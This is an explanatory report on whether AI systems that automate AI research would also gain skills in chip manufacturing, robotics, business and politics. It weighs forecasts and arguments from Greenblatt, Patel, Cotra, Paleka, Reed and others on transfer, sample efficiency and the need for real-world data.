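# Whether Automated AI Research Carries Over to Chip Factories, Robots and Companies

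## What the question asks, and why AI research is automated early

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies now use their own systems for a growing share of the work of building their next ones. This work, called AI research and development (AI R&D), includes writing and debugging code, running experiments, preparing training data and looking for better training methods. OpenAI aims to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. AI R&D is fully automated when a company's technical progress would barely slow if its human researchers left.

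Specialists disagree about whether a system good enough to automate AI research could also run a chip factory, a robot workforce, a business or an election campaign. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automated AI R&D with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants found it self-evident that such a system would succeed at many other tasks. Others expected it to fall far short in any new field until somebody paid to gather data there and adapt the system.

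Much of the dispute rests on the difference between containerised tasks and non-containerised domains. A system can do a containerised task, and a program can score it, inside a sealed computing environment, so developers can repeat it many times at low cost. Success in a non-containerised domain depends on machines, materials, people or markets outside the computer. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* episode, a debate about self-improving AI, host Dwarkesh Patel gave running a successful business and negotiating a trade deal as examples of tasks that are very hard to containerise.

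Toner and colleagues count the design and manufacture of better hardware as AI R&D wherever it improves AI. Fully automating AI R&D in this sense requires automating chip factories too, so the definition alone answers the question of whether automation carries over to them. From here on, this report uses "AI R&D" to mean only the software side, which leaves the question open.

### Three separate questions

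People who ask whether AI research skill "carries over" may mean any of three things.

They may mean direct transfer, where training or skill at one kind of task improves performance at another. If the transfer is strong enough, a system that has practised only on code and machine-learning experiments will do well in a chip factory from its first day.

They may mean that a system could learn quickly. It could be poor at factory work on day one and competent a month later, because it learns on the job or builds a new AI system to do the work. The speed depends on sample efficiency, which is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. It also depends on how much of the field requires what Toner and colleagues call serial experimentation, which is trial and error where each result shapes the next attempt, so even a team of top experts cannot work out the answer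 by reasoning alone. Simulations and automated laboratories can shorten that process in some fields, but nobody knows yet how many.

Or they may mean that the missing skills would hardly matter. An AI system that cannot persuade a parliament might still design chips, robots and factories far better than people can, and that could be enough to transform the world.

Any of these claims could be true without the others, but people often switch between them when arguing. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defended all three on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He expects training on very varied tasks to transfer, and he expects an AI system placed at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, to learn the engineering on the job. If both expectations fail in politics or business, he thinks sufficiently good hardware research would be enough. Patel's doubts were mostly about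 the first two claims, and someone who accepted all of those doubts could still have no reply to the third.

### What makes a task containerised

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, February 2026) is a set of test environments that shows what goes into a container. It is built from five papers that leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences singled out in 2025. Each environment keeps a paper's data, its scoring scripts and the older methods that the new one was meant to beat, but leaves out the new method. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can run commands and edit files on its own, then has to invent a method that beats the older ones. The five environments hold 39 sub-tasks, most of which test a method on a different dataset or setting.

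Each run takes place in an isolated environment with the necessary software already installed, so that a missing program isn't mistaken for a lack of research ability. The agent may search the web, but the designers blocked 160 addresses connected with the original papers. A script scores the work automatically, and the agent can run it while working. To check that the scoring was valid, the designers restored the missing methods and reproduced the published results with small deviations. A standard run needs one graphics processor, 12 hours and $10 of model usage.

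Tasks that are this easy to repeat took a lot of work to prepare. The designers started with 1,387 papers. An automatic filter removed those that lacked public code or data, had no experiments or needed too much computing power. That left 90, from which people chose five by hand. So even within AI research, only a minority of work is easy to seal and score. Garikaparthi and colleagues name reliable scoring as the main bottleneck in adding more tasks.

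The agents did poorly. One built on OpenAI's GPT-5 beat the best of the older methods in 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. In that run, on explaining a model's decisions about time series, it also beat the published method by about 7% averaged over the task's two main measures, though it scored below the older method on one of them. Giving the agent another 12 hours and $10 brought no improvement. It still fell short when the researchers gave it the core idea of the missing method as a hint. On one task it described the idea correctly but then built a data generator that never produced any data. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, coding agents that ran on newer models, were similarly unreliable.

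All of these models date from 2025, and scores on sealed tasks can rise very fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached nearly the maximum score fifteen months later.

### How training uses such tasks

Reinforcement learning uses a scored environment to make a model more skilled. Developers give the model a task, such as training a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in less time. The model makes many attempts, often in parallel, and a program scores each one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the steps in the better attempts more likely, and the adjusted model tries again on this task and others. Since no person has to judge the attempts, the number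 of rounds depends mostly on computing power and the supply of tasks.

AI research offers plenty of training tasks whose results can be checked. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt described a class of "containerizable, verifiable, small-scale AI R&D tasks" and presumed that companies already train on some of them. One task might be to improve a model the size of GPT-2, a 2019 system, using eight processors. Developers might also plant a subtle bug in training code and reward the model for finding it, or turn a successful real experiment into a new exercise. AI systems can write the exercises too. One AI company employee told the CSET workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself.

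Greenblatt thinks AI research suits this treatment even better than mathematics in some respects. A mathematician often cannot tell how close a proof is, but a researcher who wants to double the speed of a training run can see when she is halfway there. Improvements also tend to build on each other. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 successive improvements have produced a 33-fold speed-up, according to figures from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported by the technology news site The Decoder. METR estimated that each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human effort, most of it spent on ideas that failed. A clear score makes a task easy to practise, but the task can still be hard. Six AI models that started from an already highly optimised version of the speedrun made only small contributions.

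Staff at AI companies also know the models' strengths and weaknesses, and AI research is the job they understand best, so they naturally build and test tools for it.

### A research task beside a factory task

We can compare speeding up a small training run with a problem at a fab, a factory that makes computer chips. The yield, the share of chips that work, has dropped, and the engineers have to find out why.

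A developer can see the result of a training run within minutes or hours, and can start hundreds of variants at once. A silicon wafer goes through hundreds of processing steps over many weeks, so the effect of changing an early step may not show in finished chips until long afterwards, though inspections along the way provide partial evidence sooner. If a training run fails, the developer loses some computer time and can reset the container. A wrong guess in a chip factory can't be undone that way, and it can ruin wafers and tie up machines needed for customers' orders.

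Yield is as clear a measure as any used in a training run, but it doesn't reliably show whether the engineers' diagnosis was right. While they wait for results, a batch of chemicals can change, a part can wear down, or the fab can switch to another product. Yield may then recover for reasons unrelated to the fix, and a learner rewarded for the recovery would wrongly credit the fix.

Some of this work fits in a container. An AI system could practise on old sensor records of faults whose cause engineers later found, or on a simulated production line. A single job, including AI research, can therefore involve both work that fits in a container and work that doesn't.

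### The parts of AI research that do not fit

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has tried to list everything that AI researchers do. Its paper *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is named after O\*NET, an American database of occupations that describes research jobs too vaguely to show what AI has automated. Epoch lists more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). It calls these ratings quite subjective.

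The "Run" category includes a lot of work that no sealed environment fully captures. Staff have to watch large training runs and rescue them when something goes wrong, keep big clusters of machines healthy, and keep the public service working for its users. Hardware breaks in ways nobody scripted, and user traffic comes from outside. A benchmark can imitate such events, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, found only limited data on how well AI systems help with monitoring and troubleshooting training runs.

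Judgement about what to try is another weak spot. Researchers interviewed for Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, rated engineering tasks as easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Two years later, Chan and colleagues wrote that benchmarks still mainly covered software engineering rather than generating and ranking research ideas, although they cited an early experiment in which AI systems sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two ideas would work better. Asked for the least verifiable part of AI R&D, Greenblatt named decisions about very large experiments, where a company gets only a few tries. A company can shrink its largest runs to get more tries, but this makes the final model somewhat worse.

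Patel raised another difficulty on the Dwarkesh Podcast. If the research is meant to produce an AI system that runs businesses well, the researcher needs results from businesses to know whether a new training method helps. Even flawless research inside the container would not provide those results. Greenblatt replied that trials lasting a few days in varied real settings would give some of the feedback.

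Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, shows how much such leftovers cost. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If 80% of the work goes 100 times faster, the whole job goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8, times faster. Making that 80% instantaneous would only raise the figure to 5. Raising the share of work that is accelerated helps far more. At 95%, the same hundredfold gain makes the whole job about 17 times faster, and at 99%, about 50 times. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives an example of this effect at Anthropic, where human review became the constraint once the company's Claude models were writing more of the code.

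The CSET participants disagreed, in effect, about what happens to *p*. Some expected it to keep rising because faster research would soon overcome the remaining bottlenecks. Others thought the tasks AI is now taking over are unusually easy to specify and score, in which case quick progress on them only brings researchers to the next obstacle sooner. New kinds of human work may also keep appearing as old kinds disappear. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle this in advance, since each side can readily explain results that seem to contradict its view. For example, when an AI uses a mouse and keyboard clumsily, one side sees a deep limit and the other blames bad software tooling.

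### How far the automation has come

The companies' own figures suggest that the use of AI in research rose steeply during 2026. In September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reproduced a chart from an OpenAI report showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from near zero in February to about $600 by late August. This spending measures use and is only weak evidence of results.

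Anthropic reported the same month, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work, up from under 1% in February. The figure covers work at automation level 4, under human supervision. Level 4 has the same label on Epoch AI's scale, where it means that AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the output. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The 26% is not a suitable value for *p* in Amdahl's formula, because the supervision still takes human time.

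A more demanding test is whether AI progress could now keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in staff or computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the loop in which better AI finds better algorithms and better algorithms make better AI. In their simplest version the acceleration sustains itself when

(return to research effort) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

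Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The economists measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The loop sustains itself if one extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI R&D by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, so the loop does not yet sustain itself, though they see signs that it is strengthening. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

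One version of the same model separates narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which raises output in the wider economy. The condition for the loop depends only on narrow capability. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while factories and companies gained little, for instance because training data for their work remained scarce. Cunningham and colleagues also think that progress on easily checked tasks could eventually spill over into other tasks. The 9% estimate can't be used to distinguish between these outcomes because it is based on an index of benchmark scores, and most benchmarks are themselves containerised tasks.

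## The view that automated AI research soon brings the other skills

Some forecasters expect only a short wait between AI systems that can run AI research and AI systems that can do almost any job. Ryan Greenblatt defended this view at length on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 and put the wait at about a year. Patel, his host, split the case into three claims:

1. AI research is easy enough to check that companies can train AI systems to do it.
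2. Once those systems do all the research, they can fit four or five years of AI progress into one.
3. The AI that comes out at the end can take on any job and do it better than people.

Patel's test cases for the last claim included improving TSMC's manufacturing process and outmanoeuvring Lyndon Johnson in 1940s Texas politics.

### From small experiments to frontier research

Even the claim about training depends on transfer within AI research, because skill gained on small systems has to carry over to large ones. A model can practise thousands of times on systems the size of GPT-2, but not on frontier training runs, which may each take three months or more.

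Greenblatt would close the gap in stages. The model would train tiny systems from scratch, make small adjustments to much larger existing models, and take part in a few full-size experiments, where the company could reward decisions that turned out well. Patel pointed to rumours that subtle bugs had ruined several large training runs, but Greenblatt thinks most such bugs would show up in small runs that need little compute, where models can practise finding them. He still sees decisions about the largest experiments as the weak point, and expects the transfer to be "pretty good, but not amazing".

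Patel's main worry was that AI systems may not come up with new ways of looking at a problem. They have settled specific questions in mathematics, but they have not produced anything like group theory. He thinks machine learning also needs such ideas now and then. His example was scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as developers add data, computing power and size. A model that practises only making small training runs faster may never learn to come up with such an idea.

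Greenblatt replied that machine learning is shallow compared with mathematics. Scaling laws take very little time to explain, and he thinks most progress comes from a feel for fiddly details. For example, he thinks researchers could have had interesting results in mathematics with GPT-3, a model from 2020, if they had scaled up training it to reason step by step and got the details right.

Patel asked why, in that case, the breakthrough had to wait for so much more computing power, when plenty of people were already trying in 2022. Greenblatt answered that researchers with plenty of computing power can succeed even with a flawed implementation, but that faster work with fewer bugs would have helped too. The history is consistent with either explanation, because the field's know-how and computing power grew together.

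### Four or five years of progress in one

Five years of progress is roughly the jump from GPT-3 to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from 2026. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, and Greenblatt guesses that Mythos 5 took a little over a thousand times as many. A company can't multiply its computing power that much in a year, so better methods would have to make up the difference. Greenblatt thinks that today's methods would produce a model somewhat better than GPT-4, which came out in 2023, using only as much computing as GPT-3's training took. From comparisons like this, he estimates that five years of overall progress would take about eight years' worth of improvement in algorithms.

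*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on whether software research could accelerate sharply. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is possible and discuss four frictions that could prevent or slow it.

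One obstacle is that discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists call the returns to research effort *r*. If *r* is above 1 after full automation, the automated workforce grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty and progress accelerates, but if *r* is below 1, progress slows. Estimates from historical data for three subfields of AI centre on values between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half. The data behind these estimates are limited, and the models simplify a great deal.

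Research also needs computing power and data. Nobody has shown whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but if they do, the limited evidence available suggests that software progress alone can't produce an explosion. Hard-to-automate tasks could also hold up the rest of the work. In a theoretical model by Davidson and colleagues, fast enough automation could overcome this, but the model covers hardware research as well as software, and there are no good data on which tasks will stay hard. Finally, long training runs take time. Developers can avoid some of them by repeatedly improving an existing model, though it is unclear how far that can go.

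The point about data matters most for factories and companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that fields such as biology, which lack the fast checks of coding and AI research, may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback. This could be one cause of the split that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which algorithms improve quickly but factories gain little.

### Why the forecast dates are further apart than the expected wait

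Greenblatt's median date for full automation of AI R&D is around 2030 or 2031, and his median for AI that beats all humans on the job is around 2033. Although these medians are at least two years apart, he expects the second milestone within about a year of seeing the first.

The gap between the median dates for two milestones can be longer than the median wait between them, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose full automation arrives in 3, 5 or 10 years, and the second milestone follows 6 months, 1 year or 4 years later, with each option equally likely. The median wait is 1 year. But the nine possible totals range from 3.5 to 14 years, with a median of 7, which is 2 years after the median for full automation. A long delay at either stage pushes the second date back, so the gap between medians overstates the typical wait.

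Greenblatt had explained this earlier in 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). He estimated the wait at about 1.75 years, compared with 3.5 years between his medians. That estimate started from an easier milestone than full automation, so one would expect a longer wait. He added that the delays are probably linked, so if AI research is automated early, the other skills are likely to follow faster too.

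Others have given earlier dates than he did. In the same post, he put the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 26%, counting research as fully automated if dismissing every human would slow it by only about 5%. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gave a probability of at least 60% that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. The view appeared earlier in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence arrive within months of each other in 2027.

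### Cotra's six milestones

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has tried to make such forecasts more precise. In *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she asks what would happen to a sector's output if all the people left. In farming the answer today is that output would fall to zero, however good the tractors are. She defines three thresholds:

- Adequacy is the point where machines alone can produce something, however slowly and badly.
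- Parity is the point where losing the AI systems would slow the sector more than losing all the people. Humans may still be better at important parts of the work.
- Supremacy is the point where output would rise if the people left. Chess is already there, since a human partner adds nothing to a strong chess program.

Cotra applies these thresholds to AI research and to AI production, her term for everything physical that makes and runs AI: chips, fabs, their equipment, power plants and their suppliers. She counts AI R&D as fully automated when removing the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%, a threshold somewhat beyond parity. The sequence below follows the order she describes and includes her two median dates for parity, as Greenblatt reports them.

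| Threshold | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Within a couple of years, and possibly already here | After AI research supremacy |
| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Within a year of AI research parity | After AI production parity |

She doubts that AI agents could yet keep AI research going on their own. She guesses that they would get badly stuck and that progress would stop within weeks. She also points out that nobody would notice when agents first became able to do it, because no company would hand over its research to systems that could barely do it.

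The two parity dates are about two and a half years apart, but the arithmetic above suggests that her expected wait is shorter. Greenblatt's medians are later, at early 2031 for AI research parity and late 2034 for a version of production parity that also includes winning wars. Both forecasters expect AI to take over the physical supply chain within a few years of taking over the research. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who debated Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, thinks AI that can sustain itself without people may never arrive.

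Cotra expects automated AI research to eventually produce systems that can learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and semiconductor manufacturing, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. Her timetable depends on this. After that, she thinks, the main job would be to put AI in enough places and build enough robots and other machinery for it to control. Other people reach a similar conclusion through different arguments, some more convincing than others.

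### Whether research skill is already general skill

One argument is that research requires most of the skills that other work requires. To outdo the best human researchers, a system has to plan, notice its own mistakes, learn from a few expensive experiments and judge ideas that it can't cheaply test. None of these skills is specific to machine learning, so a system that had them all would lack only the particular knowledge of each trade, which it could presumably learn quickly.

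Greenblatt's impression of current models partly supports this view. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said they are extremely good at work with fast feedback and fairly good at the rest of research, so they don't come across as narrow savants. He also finds it hard to name a kind of mental work where models haven't improved a lot since GPT-4, though they remain worse than professionals at some of it.

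But his own tests from early 2026 show how uneven those abilities can be. He gave AI agents two huge software projects whose results were easy to check, and they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. He then used the same setup for a hard AI research task, improving something that experts had already optimised well. The agents made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

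He saw the same unevenness in the length of tasks that models could handle. For easily checked software work that needs few new ideas, he estimated that models could handle tasks about 20 times longer than in METR's test suite, whereas he had expected about four times longer.

The agents lacked taste, meaning good instincts when the right choice isn't obvious. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt wrote that taste did not yet generalise well between fields. He thought it came either from reinforcement learning in the field concerned or from pretraining, the initial training on text. He believed pretraining was improving two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If he is right, a company could give a model excellent taste in AI research by training it heavily in that field, but this would do little for its taste in chipmaking or politics.

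AI systems may also be able to automate research without much taste. Greenblatt imagined a system that did easily checked tasks a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people but was otherwise no better than current models. He thinks AI progress would still accelerate enormously, probably by some method quite unlike today's. In *AI Timelines*, an older dialogue with Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, Cotra made the less extreme claim that companies could probably speed up AI R&D by training systems directly on the work, even if those systems transfer skills less well than people do.

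So the argument from general skill holds only if models can't learn to automate AI research without also gaining the other skills. That is doubtful, because companies are training their models specifically to do AI research.

### Learning a trade on the job

Greenblatt puts more weight on fast learning. Developers would build a very large number of varied training environments in which the AI starts out not knowing its situation. It has limited resources, and a mistake can leave it worse off. To succeed, it has to work out what is going on and learn quickly from feedback. He expects that enough of this training would make the AI good at picking up unfamiliar work in general.

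Such a system would learn about making chips while working at TSMC, rather than beforehand, through a much stronger version of models' current ability to use information supplied during a task. Greenblatt suspects that most of the exercises used to train Mythos 5 look very different from its everyday use, and that transfer plus a little realistic data makes up the difference. He offered this as a bet and gave no measurements.

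His best example is software. He estimates that a current model can learn as much about a large, unfamiliar code base in an hour as a person might in a few weeks. Its understanding then levels off, well short of that of a programmer who has worked on the code for two years. Anthropic's models from 2024 and early 2025 could learn perhaps as much as a person would in a day. The trend is encouraging, but a code base is an unusually easy workplace to learn, because everything in it is in writing and a newcomer can test a guess within minutes.

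Patel doubted that intelligence can achieve so much without experience. He said a brilliant new graduate put in charge of negotiating a deal with Iran would not know what to do. Greenblatt expects that the graduate would do a pretty good job after time to train, practise and talk to people, because he considers most fields fairly shallow. Neither had evidence to settle how shallow diplomacy or process engineering is, and Patel called this an empirical question. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that AI will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside real organisations, and that this limits how fast it can progress.

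Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he expects companies to automate AI research first. He expects the much faster research that follows to lead to new kinds of AI, and eventually to superintelligence that learns on the job from as little data as a person needs, or less. He thinks the outside world will still look much as it does now at that point, but that robots will follow quickly.

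He thinks such an AI could operate a robot like Tesla's Optimus to weld parts or drive in screws without much difficulty. He expects manufacturing enough robots to take longer. Until then, the AI could direct unskilled workers through their phones, telling them where each part goes.

Kokotajlo says AI of that kind would match human data efficiency "by definition", so the definition already includes the skill in dispute. If such AI existed, capable robots might well be close, but the earlier step, from automated research to an AI that learns as efficiently as people do, needs an argument.

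That step has some merit, because researchers can study sample efficiency inside a container. Patel himself suggested an exercise in which a model has to build a system that improves as it plays the same video game repeatedly. Automated researchers could run many such experiments and keep whatever worked.

A useful early sign would be a system that trains on one genre of video game and then learns a different genre very quickly. All the participants in *AI Timelines* said that better transfer of this kind would substantially shorten their forecasts. A method that learns games quickly might still learn slowly in a chip factory, where feedback is scarce and late.

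The agents Greenblatt worked with in early 2026 did not yet learn quickly in this sense. They made mistakes that would have been obvious to someone who barely knew the project, and they weren't especially good at using his advice.

### Building the training for each field

Automated researchers could also do for other fields what human researchers have done for coding. They could collect data, build simulators and practice tasks, and train a model for each job, so no single system would need to be good at everything. This work would include training the models that control robots. Greenblatt counts developing AI for new fields "with whatever data is available" as part of AI R&D.

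Patel objects that coding models had a lot of human help. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described an industry worth tens of billions of dollars that turns experts' judgement into examples and training environments. He cited a press report that Google was paying nearly $2 billion for Mechanize, a company in this business. If models needed this help to become good programmers, he sees no reason to think they could learn to run a company or a fab without similar help.

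Greenblatt thinks expert data matters less than this suggests. He roughly estimates that AI companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing power as on data. He attributes most of the improvement in training environments since 2024 to a better understanding of what to build, along with a lot of AI labour. Patel answered that oil accounts for about 1.5% of economic output, yet the economy would stop without it. He is right that something can be essential despite its small share of spending, but one company's high price doesn't prove that expert data drives progress.

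Greenblatt proposed an experiment comparing two ways of training a model after pretraining, both with internet access. In one, Mythos 5 would design the process using current methods and very little expert data. The other would use 2024 methods and a large amount of expert data. He expects the current methods to do quite well.

Patel is working on a related test with a student, Jerry Han. They are training models on data from each year between 2019 and 2026 with the best current method, and then training models with each year's method on the best current data. Greenblatt warned that the result will need careful interpretation, because web data has improved mostly through researchers learning to select and filter it, which automated researchers could do without hiring experts.

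It is harder to know whether the training works. In his earlier post, Greenblatt listed building training environments among the jobs that may not be easy to check, and he was unsure how much damage many flawed environments would do. For coding, developers can check the finished model by running it on real programs. A simulated fab may contain an error that nobody notices until a real fab behaves differently, so Patel's point about businesses applies here too: the researchers need results from outside the container.

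Besides short real-world trials, Greenblatt points to the partial feedback that companies can collect even in fields where work is hard to score. No program can reliably score an essay, for instance, but companies can gather some human judgements and train on those. He expects AI systems to test themselves on real work and to repeat the cycle more and more often. This seems plausible for essays, where a reader can respond within minutes, but the cycle would be much slower for a company decision whose results take a year to see.

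### A later but more abrupt change

In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), the AI researcher Daniel Paleka also expects other fields to change soon after AI research, but his argument doesn't rely on skills spreading by themselves. He argues that every serious AI company is trying to automate AI research because success there speeds up everything that follows, while other jobs matter to these companies mainly as a source of money. Progress in AI research should therefore be fairly steady, since companies use each improvement as soon as they can.

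Teaching and fiction writing get much less of this attention. Paleka expects a year or two in which public models perform far below their potential on such work, because the best people are working on other things. Once AI research is automated, it makes sense for companies to turn to the other jobs and quickly automate them.

He is sceptical that training for one purpose will again improve every skill. By his account, this happened between 2019 and 2023, when companies trained ever larger models on broad internet text. Since then, companies have gone back to improving chosen skills with selected data and practice tasks. He allows that reinforcement learning may come to generalise somewhat further, but he thinks the remaining skills are more specialised and less related to each other, so large unplanned gains are less likely.

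Greenblatt and Paleka therefore disagree about what people outside AI should see in the meantime. If Greenblatt is right, models should keep getting better at work nobody trained them for, though they will lag behind their progress in AI research. Paleka expects most of the improvement in a field to come only after somebody decides to work on it. That work could transform teaching or fiction quickly, because a company can start with text it already has. For a fab or a robot workforce, the company would still have to collect much of the data from machines.

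## The view that skill has to be learned by practice in the world

Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, an essay from May, argues that collecting this data will set the pace of AI progress outside coding. He accepts that AI systems may fully automate AI research. But he doesn't expect a data centre full of brilliant automated researchers, largely cut off from the economy, to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a Fortune 500 company. His argument has five steps:

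1. Most skills come only with practice.
2. For most kinds of work, AI companies don't hold any data that a model could practise on.
3. Better sample efficiency can't fix this, because in most cases the data doesn't exist.
4. Simulation can't fix it either. Automated researchers can't score a skill they don't yet understand, and some information comes into being only when real people buy, vote or otherwise respond.
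5. So most skills will arrive only as companies put AI to work across the economy, or rebuild parts of the economy themselves.

### How much practice a skill needs

Reed bases his claim about practice on how uneven AI abilities are. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but be far from able to practise law, and it could then lose at noughts and crosses. He also cites Mechanize, which makes training environments and describes each one as a week's work by one engineer to fix one failure seen in a leading model. If skills spread easily from one task to another, fixing failures one at a time would hardly be worthwhile.

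Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, drew a similar conclusion from what companies spend money on. He argues that a star AI researcher doesn't need to make good PowerPoint slides, and that companies would have no reason to teach models a consultant's skills now if they expected automated researchers to work out everything else.

There are other explanations for that spending. Paleka's account suggests that office skills bring in money while a company works towards automating research. Teaching a model to use a common program once, during training, is also cheaper than having every copy learn it again for every customer. Patel accepts this for web browsers and similar tools, but thinks most jobs depend much more on knowledge of a particular company.

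Outsiders can't easily check how far practice on one task helps with others because, as Cotra pointed out to Narayanan in Asterisk, they don't know what a model was trained on. Reed's claim is well supported if he means only that a system needs some practice in a field before it does well there. People need practice too, which is why hospitals don't let new surgeons operate alone. The disagreement is about how much practice an AI system would need.

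Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, writes in his newsletter Interconnects (*State of play of AI progress*, 2025) that researchers solve fields when they focus on them, "not really by accident". When scores on a new test rise sharply within 18 months, it is usually because companies have made the test a goal. They pay thousands to millions of dollars for new data that looks practically identical to the test questions, though they don't train on the questions themselves.

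One of his examples was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Leading models solved at most about 5% of it at first and more than 20% soon afterwards. He doesn't think jumps like this show that models are improving as fast at everything else.

Lambert also gives an example of unplanned transfer. When he and his colleagues trained the model Tülu 3, a small set of artificial exercises in following instructions also made it better at mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find. His view differs from Reed's in an important way, because attention and money can reach a field before any AI system works there.

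### When the data does not exist

Reed argues that for most jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes. GitHub is a site where programmers share code, and a Series B is one of a start-up's early rounds of investment. He compares learning a job from this material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is the exception, because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself.

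He suggests asking a chatbot how to win at Dominion, a popular card game. Training has rewarded the model for advice that looks good, whether or not it wins games.

One reply is that people learn jobs from far fewer examples than AI models do, and automated researchers might find out how. Reed doubts that the industry has a strong record of making models learn from less data. He cites the researchers Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who credit most of the gains in efficiency to better data rather than better algorithms. But his main answer is that even a learner that needs a thousand times less data can't learn if there is none.

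That is true only until the system starts work. A new employee has no data about her employer either, and she gets it by trying things and seeing what happens. Patel makes a related point about robots. People with very little training can do useful work by controlling today's robots remotely, so he thinks robotics mainly lacks a good learner. Although the person at the controls has a lifetime of experience using her own hands, she starts with no examples of controlling that robot and gets past this because she learns quickly.

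Patel finds it "super implausible" that automated researchers could invent such a learner while lacking a child's ability to learn. This objection isn't decisive, because the programmers who built the first chess programs to beat world champions could not have beaten those champions themselves. An AI researcher might likewise design a system that learns faster than it does, if it could test its designs.

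A simple formula shows what faster learning would and wouldn't change. If attempts at a job can run side by side, then

learning time = (attempts needed × length of one attempt) / attempts running at once

Suppose a system needs 10,000 attempts to learn a job, each attempt takes a week, and a company can run 100 at once. The system would learn the job in 100 weeks. A second system that needs only 100 attempts would learn it in one week. Neither system can start until someone gives it access, and neither can finish in less than a week, the length of one attempt. If each attempt depends on the result of the last, even the second system needs 100 weeks.

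In medicine, a single attempt can take years. In the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan notes that clinical trials often require thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. A more intelligent researcher might choose better drugs to test, but would still have to wait to see what happened to the patients.

### Buying the practice

Companies can get some of this data before an AI system does any of the work. They could pay experts for it, as they already do for coding data. Reed says an AI company could also build its own factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. He counts this as involvement in the real economy, and he expects it to be slow and very expensive. Counting it this way makes his conclusion easier to defend but also weaker, because a company that can afford its own factory doesn't have to wait for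 other manufacturers to adopt AI.

Bought data may also go out of date, because jobs may change as AI takes over parts of them. Reed credits the point about jobs changing to Herbie Bradley, whose writing on AI influenced the essay.

Patel instead objects that most jobs include too many small tasks to train for separately. He describes a dinner where a biologist said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or just looked like one. An AI researcher answered that classifying images is a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel doesn't dispute this, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a custom training run for every such task would cost more than it was worth.

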